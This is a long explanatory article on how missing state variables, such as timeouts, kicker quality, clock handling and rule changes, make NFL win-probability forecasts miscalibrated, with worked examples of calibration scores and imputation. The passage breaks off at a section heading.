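# Confident errors from missing state variables in AI probability estimates

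## What is an in-game win probability, and how is it judged?

An in-game win probability is an estimate, made at a given moment in a game, of a side's chance of winning. Broadcasts usually show it as a line that moves with every play and ends at 0% or 100%. Analysts use it to compare a coach's options, and gamblers use it to price a game in progress. The NFL, the main professional league in American football, counts a game as close while each team's win probability is between 5% and 95%. By that measure, 71% of NFL games are still close after three of the four quarters, and 29% are still close at the end.

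Brill, Yurko and Wyner (2025) point out in *Exploring the difficulty of estimating win probability* that win probability is not observable but is defined by a model, which analysts estimate from data. The model can use only the facts that its builders supply. A predictor that lacks one fact about a situation can put the chance of something near 0% or 100% and be badly wrong. Sport is a small, well-recorded case of this wider problem with AI systems that state probabilities. The rules are public, every play is logged and the result arrives within hours, so anyone can go back and check.

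### The game state

A game state is the set of facts about the present moment that a model uses to make its estimate. Each fact that affects the outcome is a state variable, and it is missing if the predictor does not receive or use it. A state in American football needs more facts than one in baseball, which *Who Will Win It?* (Robberechts, Van Haaren and Davis, 2019) describes as needing little more than the score, the inning, the number of outs and the bases that runners occupy.

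A football game lasts 60 minutes. The team with the ball has four attempts, called downs, to advance ten yards. It gets four more if it succeeds, and otherwise the other team takes over. Most teams therefore kick on fourth down, either punting the ball far downfield to the opponents or, if they are close enough, trying a field goal for three points. A touchdown, scored by carrying or catching the ball beyond the opponents' goal line, is usually worth seven points, including the extra kick.

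Suppose a team leads 24–20 with 1:50 to play and has the ball on its own 30-yard line, 70 yards from the opponents' goal line, on first down with ten yards to go. A field goal would leave the opponents a point short, so they need a touchdown, and to score one they will almost certainly have to get the ball back. Whether they can depends on how many timeouts they have left.

Each team has three timeouts per half, and calling one stops the game clock until the next snap, the backward pass that starts a play. A leading team "kneels" to run out the clock. The quarterback takes the snap and touches a knee to the ground, which ends the play but leaves the clock running. Under NFL rules, his team then has 40 seconds to snap the ball again.

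If each kneel takes two seconds, leaders facing opponents with no timeouts snap the ball at 1:50, 1:08 and 0:26. The third kneel ends with 24 seconds left, and the game is over because the leaders may wait 40 seconds before the next snap. If the opponents have one timeout, the leaders reach fourth down with 24 seconds left and probably have to punt. With two timeouts, 64 seconds are left at that point, and with three, 104. The score, clock, possession, field position and down at the first snap are the same in all four cases.

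### Four ways to build a model

The oldest method is a table of past frequencies. To estimate a team's chances, an analyst finds all earlier teams in the same state and counts how many won. Baseball had such models in the 1960s, and they work well there because, as Robberechts and colleagues explain, the sport has few distinct states and more than a century of records. Football is harder to fit in a table because its 3,600 seconds, 99 yard lines and four downs make about 1.4 million combinations, even without the score, yards to go or timeouts. *Estimating Win Probability for NFL Games* (Ruscio and Brady, 2021) uses a database of 674,311 plays from 16 seasons. A football table must therefore pool plays that are similar but not identical. Brian Burke, whose model did much to popularize the statistic in football, put plays into bins and then adjusted and smoothed the results, according to *nflWAR*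 (Yurko, Ventura and Horowitz, 2018).

A second method models the final margin. The statistician Hal Stern found in 1991 that NFL margins scatter around the bookmakers' point spread (the number of points by which they expect the favourite to win) in a bell curve with a standard deviation of about 14 points. He later treated the score difference as a random walk in continuous time, which gives a formula for any moment of the game:

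P(win) = Φ( (ℓ + (1 − t)μ) / (σ√(1 − t)) )

Here ℓ is the team's current lead, t the fraction of the game played, μ the team's expected margin over a whole game, σ the standard deviation of that margin, and Φ the cumulative normal distribution. The current lead counts in full, while the pregame expectation shrinks in proportion to the time left. The uncertainty shrinks more slowly, in proportion to the square root of the time left.

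Pro Football Reference's *The P-F-R Win Probability Model* applies this idea with σ = 13.45 and the point spread as μ. For a 3-point favourite that leads by 7 with ten minutes left, the expected final margin is 7 + 3 × (10/60) = 7.5 points and the standard deviation is 13.45 × √(10/60) = 5.49. The win probability is then 91.3% if a tie counts as half a win. This calculation leaves out who has the ball, so the site adds "expected points", the average net value of the next score given down, distance and field position. If the opponents have a first down 20 yards from the favourite's goal line, their position is worth 4.24 points, which lowers the expected margin to 3.26 and the win probability to 72.3%.

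The same formula gives the team that leads an evenly matched opponent 24–20 with 1:50 left a 98.0% chance of winning. The result is the same whether the opponent has three timeouts or none, because the formula has no term for timeouts. Brill and colleagues observe that models of this kind can include only a few variables and that their assumptions fail towards the end of a game. Pro Football Reference evidently came to a similar view, since in 2016 it introduced a different model for the last five minutes, when the difference between a 2-point and a 4-point lead matters far more than a bell curve allows.

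Exact backward calculation starts at the end of the game, where the win probability is 1 for a win, 0 for a loss and ½ for a tie, and works back one play at a time. Each state's win probability is the average of the win probabilities of the states that could follow it, weighted by how likely each one is. Brill and colleagues demonstrate this with a toy sport called "random walk football", played on a field four yards long. On each play the ball moves one yard left or right with equal chance. Reaching an end scores a point and returns the ball to the middle, and a coin flip decides the game if the score is tied at the end. Suppose the score is level, one play remains and the ball is a yard from the opponents' goal. Half the time the team scores and wins, and half the time the ball moves back to the middle and the game goes to a coin flip. The team's win probability is therefore ½ × 1 + ½ ×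 ½ = 0.75. The win probabilities for all states with one play left give those for states with two plays left, and so on back to the opening play.

For real football, the method needs the rules written as a complete set of states and moves, plus a probability for every result of the next play. *A Reinforcement Learning Based Approach to Play Calling in Football* (2021) does this for late-game situations. It scores a certain win as one and a certain loss as zero, and treats the resulting values as win probabilities. A common shortcut is to simulate the rest of the game many times and count the wins.

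The fourth method, now the usual one in football, is to fit a statistical model to play-by-play records that include each game's final result. Yurko and colleagues fitted a regression in which smooth curves and simple terms add up to the log-odds of winning. Their inputs are the score difference adjusted for expected points, the time left in the half and in the game, a marker for the last two minutes of a half, and each team's remaining timeouts. Baldwin (2020), in *nflfastR EP, WP, CP xYAC, and xPass models*, describes a successor that uses boosted trees, a long series of small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. It uses much the same information, but enters down, distance and field position separately and adds home advantage and which team receives the second-half kickoff. A second version also includes the point spread.

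Such a program takes a game state as one row of numbers. The sample row in the documentation of nflfastR's *calculate_win_probability* (2025) describes an opening play: score difference 0, 3,600 seconds left, first down, 10 yards to go, 75 yards from the goal line, three timeouts each. A large part of the appeal of a model like this is that nobody has to write out the rules of football for it, but it then has to learn the effects of those rules from game results. Brill and colleagues tested how well that works by fitting boosted trees to simulated games of their toy sport, where they knew the true win probabilities. With 4,101 games, about the size of the real historical record, intervals wide enough to contain the true win probability 90% of the time were 6.3 percentage points wide on average.

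Some models combine these methods. The 2026 release notes from nflverse, a family of open-source football software, describe one that models the final margin and adds corrections from boosted trees.

### Scoring the forecasts

Ten made-up forecasts can show how analysts grade these models. A model gives five teams a 90% chance of winning, and four of them win. It gives five other teams a 60% chance, and three win.

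| Forecast | Result | Number of games | Squared error, each | Minus log of the probability given to the result, each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | won | 4 | 0.01 | 0.105 |
| 90% | lost | 1 | 0.81 | 2.303 |
| 60% | won | 3 | 0.16 | 0.511 |
| 60% | lost | 2 | 0.36 | 0.916 |

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match the frequency of outcomes. About 60% of the teams given a 60% chance should win, and here they did. Only 80% of the teams given a 90% chance won, so those forecasts were overconfident, meaning closer to 0% or 100% than the outcomes justify. Sharpness is how far forecasts move from the base rate towards 0% or 100%. Seven of the ten teams won, so the base rate is 70%, and a forecaster who gave every team a 70% chance would have no sharpness.

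Three scores measure this. In their formulas, p is the stated probability, y is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and N is the number of forecasts.

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (p − y)²

Log loss = −(1/N) Σ [ y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p) ]

Calibration error = Σ (n_b/N) × |average p in bin b − share of wins in bin b|

The Brier score is the average squared error, here 2.05/10 = 0.205. Log loss is the average of the last column, 6.09/10 = 0.609. For the calibration error the analyst groups the forecasts into bins, b, each with n_b forecasts, and averages the gaps between stated and observed rates. The gaps here are 0.10 and 0, each with half the weight, which makes 0.05. Lower is better for all three. Keeping the ten results fixed and changing only the forecasts shows how differently the scores behave:

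| Forecasts for the two groups | Brier score | Log loss | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% and 70% | 0.210 | 0.611 | 0 |
| 80% and 60% | 0.200 | 0.587 | 0 |
| 90% and 60% | 0.205 | 0.609 | 0.05 |
| 99% and 60% | 0.218 | 0.801 | 0.095 |

Forecasting 70% for every game gives a calibration error of zero but no information about any particular game. The original forecasts are overconfident, but they have a better Brier score and log loss because they separate the stronger group from the weaker. Raising the 90% forecasts to 99% makes the Brier score about 6% worse and log loss about 32% worse, nearly all of it from one lost game. A failed forecast of 100% would make log loss infinite, while its squared error could never exceed 1.

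Published models score well on these measures. Baldwin tested his model on each of 20 seasons after training it on all the others. With bins five percentage points wide, its calibration error was 0.0055, or about half a percentage point, compared with 0.0397 for Yurko and colleagues' older model. Adding the point spread greatly reduced log loss, from 0.52 to 0.44, but slightly raised the calibration error, to 0.0066. A low calibration error is therefore weak evidence that a model has all the inputs it needs.

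Averages over whole games can also hide where a model does badly. Ruscio and Brady compared Pro Football Reference's formula with a random forest, which averages the estimates of many decision trees. The two had nearly identical Brier scores (0.15185 for the formula and 0.15188 for the forest), but the formula was slightly more accurate early in games, and the forest was more accurate from soon after halftime to the end of regulation play.

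### When a confident forecast fails

In a playoff game of the 2017 season, Kansas City led Tennessee 21–3 at halftime. Early in the third quarter, Yurko and colleagues' model gave Kansas City roughly a 95% chance of winning, but Tennessee won 22–21. If a model is well calibrated, teams it gives a 95% chance lose about 5% of the time, so this loss alone doesn't show that the estimate was wrong, though it may have been.

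The same goes for a 99% forecast that fails. The probability may have been correct, if 99% of teams in exactly that state win and this team was among the other 1%. Or it may have been too high, perhaps because the model lacked a relevant fact. One game is not enough to determine which. If a model made one 99% forecast in each of the 272 games of an NFL regular season, and every probability was correct, two or three forecasts should still fail, and the chance of at least one failure would be over 93%.

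A single failure is some evidence against a 99% forecast, because it is ten times as likely if the true chance was 90%. But someone who initially favoured 99% over 90% by 50 to 1 should still favour it by 5 to 1 afterwards. Small samples of forecasts are not much better evidence. If five teams each have a 90% chance of winning, at least one will lose 41% of the time, so the invented model above might not be overconfident. College Football Data, which publishes win probabilities for college games, similarly cautions that its model's calibration concerns rates over a large sample and does not make any single prediction certain. More plays from the same game don't settle the matter either, because a forecast that stays at 99% for forty plays is still tested against only one result.

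## What happened when win-probability models left out a state variable?

The fullest record of such omissions comes from nfl4th, an open-source program that estimates whether an NFL team should punt, try a field goal or "go for it" on fourth down. Going for it means running an ordinary play and giving up the ball if it fails. Ben Baldwin, who also described the nflfastR model, maintains the program. By late November 2026 he had rebuilt most of it and published a long list of what the old version got wrong. Much of the evidence on missing variables in sport is similar, because a model's maker usually names an omission after fixing it and doesn't give the error on any particular play. Baldwin's list includes no specific forecast near 0% or 100% that failed because of an omission, and several of the errors pulled forecasts towards 50%.

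The program works out the team's win probability under each option and recommends the highest. Baldwin and Carl (2026), in *Functions to Calculate Optimal Fourth Down Decisions in the National Football League*, give this formula for going for it:

WP(go) = p × WP(success) + (1 − p) × WP(failure)

Here p is the probability of gaining the first down. If p is 50%, and the team would have a 60% chance of winning after a success and 40% after a failure, going for it gives the team a 50% chance of winning. If punting gives it a 47% chance, the program recommends going for it by three percentage points. The same formula works for a field goal, with p as the probability of making the kick.

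A missing fact can therefore distort either p or the win probabilities that follow success and failure. An error in p changes the overall win probability in proportion to the gap between those two win probabilities. In this example the gap is 20 points, so raising p by eight points adds only 1.6 points to the overall win probability. On the last play of a close game the gap may be 100 points, and the same change in p would add all eight.

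### The away team's timeouts

Starting with version 1.0.3, which nflverse released in August 2023, nfl4th averaged two estimates of win probability, one from nflfastR and one from a new model of the home team's chances. The new model received the home team's remaining timeouts but not the away team's. nflverse disclosed this omission in a parenthesis in the 2026 release notes.

The old source code shows how this probably happened. One function calculates both teams' timeouts. Another selects the columns to pass to the model, and its list ends with "home_timeouts_remaining" twice. The programmer presumably meant the last entry to be the away team's. The program is written in R, which raises no error when such a list names a column twice and keeps only one copy. The program apparently ran this way for more than three years, while its code was public.

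Other parts of the program limited the error. The script that tuned nflfastR's model, *tune spread wp*, includes both teams' timeouts, so the omission affected only half of the average. The old code also had hand-written rules for the end of the game, in a file called *decision functions*. They treat a win as certain for a team that leads and has a first down if fewer than 120 seconds remain and the opponents have no timeouts. The limit is 80 seconds if the opponents have one timeout and 40 if they have two. These rules use the correct timeouts for both teams and override the models. The error remained in situations that no rule covered, such as a home team's narrow lead with three minutes to play, when the away team's timeouts matter a great deal.

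The sports site The Ringer cites a 2014 estimate by ESPN's Brian Burke that each timeout is worth about 3.1 percentage points of win probability. NFL Football Operations' *How do NFL coaches use their timeouts?* (2021) gives the same estimate as about 3% and applies it to second-half timeouts.

The evidence behind this number is not strong. *Value of a Timeout* (Soltoff, 2016) repeated Burke's analysis on 3,560 first downs near midfield in the third quarter, with the team in possession tied or ahead by up to seven points. When both teams had all three timeouts, the team with the ball won 68.2% of the time. When its opponents had two, it won 71.7% of the time, 3.5 points more. Soltoff then fitted a regression that also controlled for score, time and field position. Each timeout the opponents had left was associated with a drop of about 2.9 points in the team's chance of winning, close to Burke's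 figure, but the 95% interval runs from a 7.5-point drop to a 1.6-point rise. Contrary to expectation, each extra timeout of the team's own was associated with a slightly lower chance of winning, though neither estimate is statistically significant.

Burke's figure still gives a rough idea of the error in nfl4th. If the away team has one timeout left in the third quarter instead of three, the home team's chances should be 6.2 percentage points higher, at 3.1 points per timeout. The home-team model would miss nearly all of this difference, since most teams still have three timeouts at that stage (the defence did on 88% of the plays in Soltoff's sample). Averaging its estimate with nflfastR's would reduce the error to about three points if nflfastR's was correct.

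Late in a game, the value of a timeout can be far from the average. In the kneel-down example from the previous section, whether the trailing team gets the ball back depends on a timeout. The Ringer describes a 2022 game in which Denver trailed Seattle by a point with about 65 seconds left. Denver had three timeouts but let 45 seconds run off before using one, and its win probability fell by more than eight percentage points in Pro Football Reference's model. Strictly, that drop reflects the lost seconds, but teams use late timeouts to save time.

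When the home team led late, the model would have been too confident of a home win if the away team had all its timeouts left, and not confident enough if it had none. nflverse doesn't report how often the missing timeout data caused overconfidence, or how much error it caused on its own. The rebuilt model, which included many other changes, improved log loss on recent first downs only from 0.4651 to 0.4639.

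The new version of nfl4th also reports how firm each recommendation is. It values a play with 200 alternative versions of its main models, each fitted to a different random resample of past games. Baldwin and Carl caution that the spread among these versions reflects sampling uncertainty but not every source of model error, such as missing variables. If Baldwin had applied this procedure to the old home-team model, all 200 versions would have lacked the away team's timeouts, so their estimates could have been close together but wrong.

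### Kickers and desperate teams

The old field goal model did not account for who was kicking. This matters little for short kicks, but teams attempt very long ones mainly when they trust their kicker, so the historical record overstates how often an ordinary kicker would make them. Suppose that half the league's kickers make 70% of their kicks from 57 yards and the other half make 40%. If only the teams with the better kickers try, the recorded success rate will be 70%, although the average across the league is 55%.

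Baldwin had noticed the symptom long before this diagnosis. The code in *decision functions* cuts the estimated probability of making a long kick by a tenth. A comment describes this as a "hacky way" to avoid "crazy high probs", and another says that any team using the program should supply estimates for its own kicker. The program's introductory page, nflverse's *nfl4th*, lists the kicker and the weather among the missing inputs and describes the effect of such gaps on recommendations as marginal.

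The 2026 correction was larger than that suggests, lowering the estimated chance of making a kick of 55 to 61 yards by 5 to 10 percentage points. When a team trails by two and tries a 58-yard field goal on the last play, its win probability equals its chance of making the kick, so it falls by the full amount. Earlier in a game, if a make and a miss differ by 20 points of win probability, the correction changes win probability by one or two points. The old estimates were too high but not overconfident, because a long kick is usually far from certain to be made or missed.

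The repair lowers the curve to suit a typical team but still doesn't include the kicker's identity as an input, so the estimate may now be too low for a team with an exceptional kicker.

Desperation had a similar effect on fourth-down conversions. The old model used the down, the distance, the field position, the era, the type of stadium roof, and the bookmakers' expectations for the game, but not the score or clock. Teams rarely go for it with eight or more yards to gain unless they are losing and running out of time. With eight to ten yards to gain, teams convert 36% of the time in late or desperate situations and 28% otherwise. nflverse counts a situation as late or desperate if a team trails in the last ten minutes or in overtime, or if its win probability is below 15%. The notes include no explanation for the gap, but one plausible reason is that defences protecting a lead will give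 up a medium gain to prevent a touchdown.

Most of the long attempts come from desperate teams, so a single pooled rate must be above 32%, the midpoint between the two groups' rates. That makes it four to eight points too high for a team in an ordinary situation and up to four points too low for a desperate one. A coach whose team was tied in the second quarter would have received odds based mostly on teams that were about to lose.

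The old model also had an error in the opposite direction, because Baldwin had trained it on games from 2014 to 2019 and conversions have since become more common. For fourth downs from 2020 to 2026, it predicted a 52% success rate, but teams achieved 57%. With 11 or more yards to gain, its predictions were up to nine percentage points too low. Brill and Wyner (2024) had already pointed out the higher rates in *Fourth Down Conversion Frequencies Are Higher Than You Think*. In an ordinary fourth-and-long situation, the two errors at least partly cancelled, so fixing only one could have made the forecast worse.

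After all the repairs, nfl4th recommended going for it on 48% of fourth downs in the first nine weeks of the 2026 season, up from 43% before the repairs. It now recommends going for it more often with two to six yards to gain, and less often with seven or more in normal situations. The omissions had therefore affected its advice as well as its probabilities, though these figures don't measure how many games the better advice would have won.

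Some omissions were as harmless as Baldwin had supposed. The old model left out the chance that the defence would take the ball on a failed attempt and run it back for a touchdown. The reason given on the introductory page is that this happened only four times in 1,236 attempts in 2018 and 2019. When Baldwin added it in 2026, the advantage of going for it fell by 0.04 points on average and by 0.5 at most. The notes give the largest effect on a single play for only a few repairs, including this one.

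### Seconds that stayed on the clock

A program can also accept an input and fail to use it. After a successful fourth-down play that doesn't score, the clock usually keeps running while the teams line up, and about 37 seconds pass between that snap and the next one. The old program deducted only six. Users could enter extra seconds to deduct, and the program was supposed to deduct more for teams leading late in the game, but neither adjustment had any effect. A line of code meant to keep the clock from going below zero set the time remaining after every possible result of a play to the longest of those times. Results without the extra deduction always had more time left, so their time replaced the reduced time.

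Suppose a team leads with 2:20 to play and its opponents have no timeouts. It goes for it on fourth down and succeeds, and its player is tackled in bounds at 2:14. The clock runs to 2:00, when the NFL stops it automatically for the two-minute warning. The team can then use up the rest of the game with three kneels. The old program valued this first down as if the next snap came at 2:14. That was outside its own 120-second rule, so it used the models' estimate even though the game was effectively over.

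The error could make an almost hopeless position look playable for a trailing team. If a team without a timeout gains a first down short of the end zone on a play that starts in the last seven seconds, the clock runs out before another snap 84% of the time. That falls to 65% for plays that start with seven to 10 seconds left, and 44% with 10 to 15 seconds left. The new program accounts for the chance that time runs out.

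Punts had a related problem. A team that punts while losing may never get the ball back, because its opponents can kneel until time expires. One of the changes nflverse lists is that such a punt is now worth nothing. The old code already had a rough version of this rule, with the limits of 120, 80 and 40 seconds given above. With the timing from the earlier kneel-down example, the actual limits are 120 seconds if the punting team has no timeouts, 86 if it has one, 46 if it has two and 6 if it has three. The old limits were therefore correct for no timeouts, six seconds too low for one or two, and missing for three. In the cases the old rule missed, the program overestimated the punting team's chance of winning, which should have been zero.

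All these clock errors made a settled game look closer than it was. So did the old college football model described in *Revamping Win Probability for 2025* (2025), which gave roughly even odds to a team almost certain to win from the goal line. These estimates were underconfident, but that might matter to a coach as much as overconfidence would, because a model can rate a punt that leaves no chance of winning above a fourth-down attempt that has a small one.

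### Omissions in other models

nflfastR once lacked something more basic than timeouts. In an early version, neither of its win-probability models had field position as an input, which nflverse called "an oversight" when adding it. There is no figure for the error, but it was probably smaller than it sounds. Until February 2021 the function that calculated win probability required expected points, which already reflect field position.

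A summary like that works for most of a game but can fail at the end. A team on fourth down at the opponents' 30-yard line might have about the same expected points as one on first down near midfield. If both trail by two with five seconds left, the team at the 30 can try a field goal of less than 50 yards, while the other needs a much longer kick or a desperate throw. The team at the 30 is therefore much more likely to win, despite the similar expected points.

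Sports Info Solutions' *A New Expected Points Model* explains more clearly how a model's maker found an omission. The company's model estimated expected points, not win probability. Its inputs were the down, the yards to go, the distance from the end zone and whether the team in possession was at home. Analysts compared its predictions with actual scoring, separately by time remaining and by who was ahead. In the fourth quarter, losing teams scored more than the model predicted because they hurried, and winning teams scored less because they slowed down. These errors partly cancel, so an average over all teams would hide much of the problem.

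Sports Info Solutions added three inputs: the part of the game, the minutes left near the end of each half, and whether the team in possession was winning, losing or tied late in the fourth quarter. Its NFL predictions then closely matched actual scoring. The college model also improved, but it now predicted too much scoring by losing teams and too little by winning ones. The company suggests this is because college teams differ more in quality than NFL teams. It had deliberately left out team strength to measure teams against an average. That is sensible for a model that rates performances, but a model that forecasts who will win needs to account for which teams are playing.

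In *We Have A New Win Probability Model*, Richardett explains that the analysis site American Soccer Analysis changed its in-game model to account for each team's strength, based on earlier games. The new version also lets the estimate move more between goals, to reflect the chances each side creates. The old model could treat two teams with the same score and time left as more alike than they were, even if one was much stronger or was dominating the game. This would make forecasts too cautious about the stronger side and too hopeful about the weaker one.

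### When the rules or the game change

A rule can also be a missing variable. A model can leave out a rule that stays the same for years, until the league changes it. The old nfl4th code placed the receiving team on its own 25-yard line after every kickoff. That was right on average from 2016 to 2023, but after the NFL changed its kickoff rules, the average first snap moved to the 30 in 2024 and the 31 from 2025 on.

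A six-yard error in field position is small but has a measurable effect on win probability. If each yard is worth about 0.06 points, a round figure for illustration, the error is worth 0.36 points. In the formula used by Pro Football Reference, that changes win probability by about 2.6 percentage points when evenly matched teams are tied with ten minutes left, which is close to Burke's value for a timeout. The error recurs after every score, but a forecast of 50% that should be 47% is hardly overconfident.

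The reverse mistake is to apply today's rules to old games. Until August 2021, according to nflverse, nflfastR calculated win probabilities before extra-point kicks as if the ball were at the 15-yard line, even in seasons when it was much closer. Errors in the game records can do similar harm. The released play-by-play had the wrong running score for Jacksonville's home games in 2001 and 2002, and Baldwin trained the new nfl4th models on corrected versions.

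The rebuilt nfl4th fills a gap in overtime data with an assumption. NFL overtime originally ended with the first score. A later format let the game continue if that score was a field goal on the opening possession. The current format, adopted for the postseason in 2022 and the regular season in 2025, gives both teams the ball. The right value of a field goal therefore depends on the season, the type of game and how many possessions there have been. nfl4th can use all three, but people who enter a play by hand may leave out the possession number. The program then assumes that a tied game is in its first possession and that a trailing team is in the second.

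Guessing that a drive is the first possession of overtime is reasonable, but it can be badly wrong. Suppose both teams have had the ball, the score is still tied, and one of them lines up for a short field goal. If the kick is good, the game is over, but a model that treats this as the first possession calculates as if the opponents would still get a chance to reply. The resulting win probability is too low for the kicking team, but it looks like any other percentage, so a reader can't tell from it that part of the input was a guess.

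The strongest suggestion of actual overconfidence comes from the 2020 NFL season, when the style of play changed. The Ringer's *The NFL Is Changing Faster Than Win Probability Models Can Understand* (2020) counted eight games by Week 8 in which a team lost after ESPN's model had given it at least a 98% chance of winning. Atlanta lost three of them, after reaching 99.9%, 99.6% and 98.7%. If every game produced one 98% favourite, only two or three should have lost in the roughly 120 games played by then.

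The article's explanation is that the models were trained on seasons with less scoring. Teams were averaging 25.3 points a game in 2020, above the previous record of 23.6, set in 1948. When teams score more easily, a lead of a given size is less safe, and a model that doesn't use the current scoring level as an input will overrate it. nflverse later measured a rise in fourth-down conversions, which fits this explanation because trailing teams depend on them most. Pro Football Reference's model had also given Atlanta a 99.9% and a 99.8% chance of winning in two of the games, so the problem, if there was one, was not limited to ESPN's model.

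The count is still weak evidence. The Ringer examined the collapses after ESPN had publicized them, when it is hardest to tell an unlucky season from a faulty model. One team also had three of the eight losses. The article doesn't test its explanation by giving a model the higher scoring rate and checking whether the 98% forecasts come down.

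## Why would a missing variable make a forecast overconfident and not just vaguer?

A missing variable makes a forecast overconfident only if the predictor also fails to average correctly over the variable's possible values. A predictor that averages correctly stays calibrated, and its forecasts become less extreme on the whole. It can still be badly wrong in particular cases, but only rarely when its forecast is near 100%.

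Suppose a football team leads by one point with 30 seconds left, and its opponents have the ball. A field goal would put the opponents ahead, but the model has no data on whether they are close enough to try one. Suppose also that the opponents are out of range in 95% of such games, and that the leading team then wins 99% of the time. In the other 5%, the opponents are in range, and the leading team wins only 40% of the time.

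| Opponents' position | Games | Leaders win | Forecast with the position | Forecast without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Out of range | 9,500 | 9,405 | 99% | 96.05% |
| In range | 500 | 200 | 40% | 96.05% |
| All | 10,000 | 9,605 | | |

The blind forecast is 0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.40 = 96.05%. This matches the win rate over all 10,000 games, but it is about three points too low in 9,500 of them and 56 points too high in the other 500. A model can produce this forecast without data on field-goal range. A frequency table does it by counting wins among all games with this score and clock, and a fitted model does it by minimizing its Brier score or log loss, since both are lowest when the forecast equals the win rate.

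### Averaging over what the model cannot see

The same reasoning works for any missing variable. Let s be the facts that the model receives and h the fact that it does not. Let q be the chance of winning given both, and p the chance given s alone. By the law of total probability, p is the average of q over the possible values of h, weighted by how common each value is in that situation:

p(s) = Σ P(h | s) × q(s, h)

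The cases in which the model forecasts 96.05% may come from many different visible situations. The win rate in each situation is 96.05%, so the whole group also has a win rate of 96.05%, and the forecast is calibrated.

The law of total variance shows what the model loses:

Var(q) = Var(p) + average of Var(q | s)

The last term is the variation in q among cases that look identical to the model. It cannot be negative, so p never varies more than q. Both have the same average, the base rate, so the missing variable makes the model's forecasts less sharp. In the example, the informed forecasts have a standard deviation of 12.9 percentage points, while the blind forecast is the same every time.

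*On Individual Risk* (Dawid, 2014) describes this relation for two weather forecasters. One knows only whether it rained on earlier days, and the other also knows past temperatures and wind speeds. If both use what they know properly, then on the days when the less informed forecaster says 40%, the other's forecasts will vary but average 40% in the long run.

Hiding a variable makes forecasts less extreme only on average. In the 500 games with the opponents in range, the blind forecast is much closer to 100% than the informed one. Krüger and Ziegel (2018) prove in *Generic Conditions for Forecast Dominance* that if one forecaster knows everything another knows and more, and both average correctly over what they don't know, the better informed one's forecasts are more spread out by every convex measure. One such measure is distance from 50%, which averages 47.05 points for the informed forecasts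 and 46.05 for the blind one. The hidden fact can change the leaders' chances by 59 points, but hiding it makes the forecasts only one point less extreme on average, so the blind forecast hardly looks vague. It would be noticeably vaguer, at 69.5%, if the opponents were in range half the time.

Extra information never makes the expected score worse if the forecaster uses it correctly. *The Role of the Information Set for Forecasting* (Holzmann and Eulert, 2014) shows this for a broad family of scores that includes the Brier score and log loss. The expected score stays the same only if the extra information never changes the forecast.

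Correct averaging also limits how often a confident forecast can be badly wrong. If the leaders' real chance of winning is 40% or less in some share of games, they lose at least 60% of those games. With a calibrated forecast of 96.05%, they lose only 3.95% of all games, so that share can be at most 3.95/60, or 6.6%. The limit is 1.7% for a forecast of 99% and 0.17% for 99.9%.

A model that exceeds these limits is not averaging correctly. *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* (2017) makes the general point that a forecast is calibrated if and only if it is the correct average given some set of information. An overconfident forecast is therefore not the correct average for any set of information, however small. Poor fitting can cause overconfidence even when no variable is missing. When a variable is missing, overconfidence can also arise in at least four other ways.

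### The hidden case becomes more common

The results above assume that the model forecasts the same mix of cases it learned from. Krüger and Ziegel state this as the condition that the joint behaviour of forecasts and outcomes must not change over time.

Suppose that after training, opponents start to reach field-goal range in 30% of these games. The leaders now win 0.70 × 0.99 + 0.30 × 0.40 = 81.3% of the time, but the model still predicts 96.05%. It is overconfident by almost 15 percentage points, and the leaders lose nearly five times as often as it predicts. The win rate within each kind of game hasn't changed, so if a model had the opponents' position as an input, its predictions of 99% and 40% would still be accurate.

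When a confident forecast depends on a bad case being rare, a change in the mix can make it much too high but only slightly too low. The share of games with opponents in range can fall by only five points, which would raise the true win rate to 99% and leave the model slightly underconfident. It can rise by up to 95 points, and each point lowers the true win rate by 0.59 points.

In football, new kickoff rules that give teams a better starting position would raise the share, though very unlikely from 5% to 30%. If The Ringer is right that the rise in scoring in 2020 caused a run of failed 98% forecasts, that would be a real case of this kind. Retraining on recent games would restore calibration, but the model's new forecast of 81.3% would still be 41 points too high when the opponents are in range.

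### Assuming the likeliest value

A model may also have an input for the missing fact but receive no value for it. Its builder can then average over the possible values or fill in one of them. In the example, the most likely value is "out of range", and filling it in gives a forecast of 99%. The leaders win 96.05% of the time, so they lose about four times as often as the forecast implies.

The three-point error grows as the alternatives to the assumed value become more common. If the opponents are in range 30% of the time, "out of range" is still the most likely value, so the model's forecast is still 99%, almost 18 points too high. Averaging over both possibilities would lower the forecast as "in range" became more likely, but a model that assumes the most likely value keeps the same forecast until "in range" becomes the more likely of the two.

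Assuming the most likely value of a missing variable produces overconfidence when that value makes the result nearly certain, as it does here. In other cases, the forecast can be wrong without being overconfident. If the opponents were in range 60% of the time, the model would assume that they were and give the leaders a 40% chance, although the leaders would win 63.6% of these games. Similarly, nfl4th's assumption that a tied overtime game is in its first possession can make its estimate of the kicking team's chances too low. Language models may make similar assumptions when a question omits a fact.

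Filling in an average value does not solve the problem. Suppose a logistic regression, which adds up effects on the log-odds of winning, has an input that is 1 if the opponents are in range and 0 if they are not. If the value is missing, the builder might enter the mean, 0.05. The model then averages the log-odds of 99% (out of range) and 40% (in range) with weights of 0.95 and 0.05, which gives a 98.7% chance of winning. That is nearly as overconfident as assuming the opponents are out of range.

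This happens because equal steps in log-odds produce smaller and smaller steps in probability as the probability approaches 100%. *What to Expect of Classifiers?* (2019) proves that if a logistic regression's prediction would be above 50% for every possible value of the missing inputs, filling in their means gives a prediction at least as high as the correct average. The football example does not meet this condition, since one value gives 40%, but the prediction is still too high.

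Builders have a practical reason to take such shortcuts. Averaging over one missing input with two values takes a single line of arithmetic, but the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of missing inputs. *What to Expect of Classifiers?* also shows that computing the exact average for a logistic regression is NP-hard even when the inputs follow a very simple distribution, so no known method is fast in every case. For decision trees, which many win-probability models use, *Handling Missing Data in Decision Trees* (2020) gives an exact and efficient method if the builder has a suitable model of how the inputs vary together.

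Experiments mostly favour averaging. *On Tractable Computation of Expected Predictions* (2019) compares it with filling in the most probable combination of missing values, the shortcut in the football example, and concludes that averaging can generally do better. For classifiers, however, the comparison measures how often the predicted class is right, so it would miss a forecast moving from 96% to 99% with the same predicted winner.

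*When Pattern-by-Pattern Works* (2025) examines the probabilities themselves. In its simulations with non-linearly related inputs, a version of mean-filling was miscalibrated. Multiple imputation, which fills each gap several times with different plausible values to approximate an average, gave the best estimates, but even these were not close to the true probabilities.

### The hidden variable selects the cases

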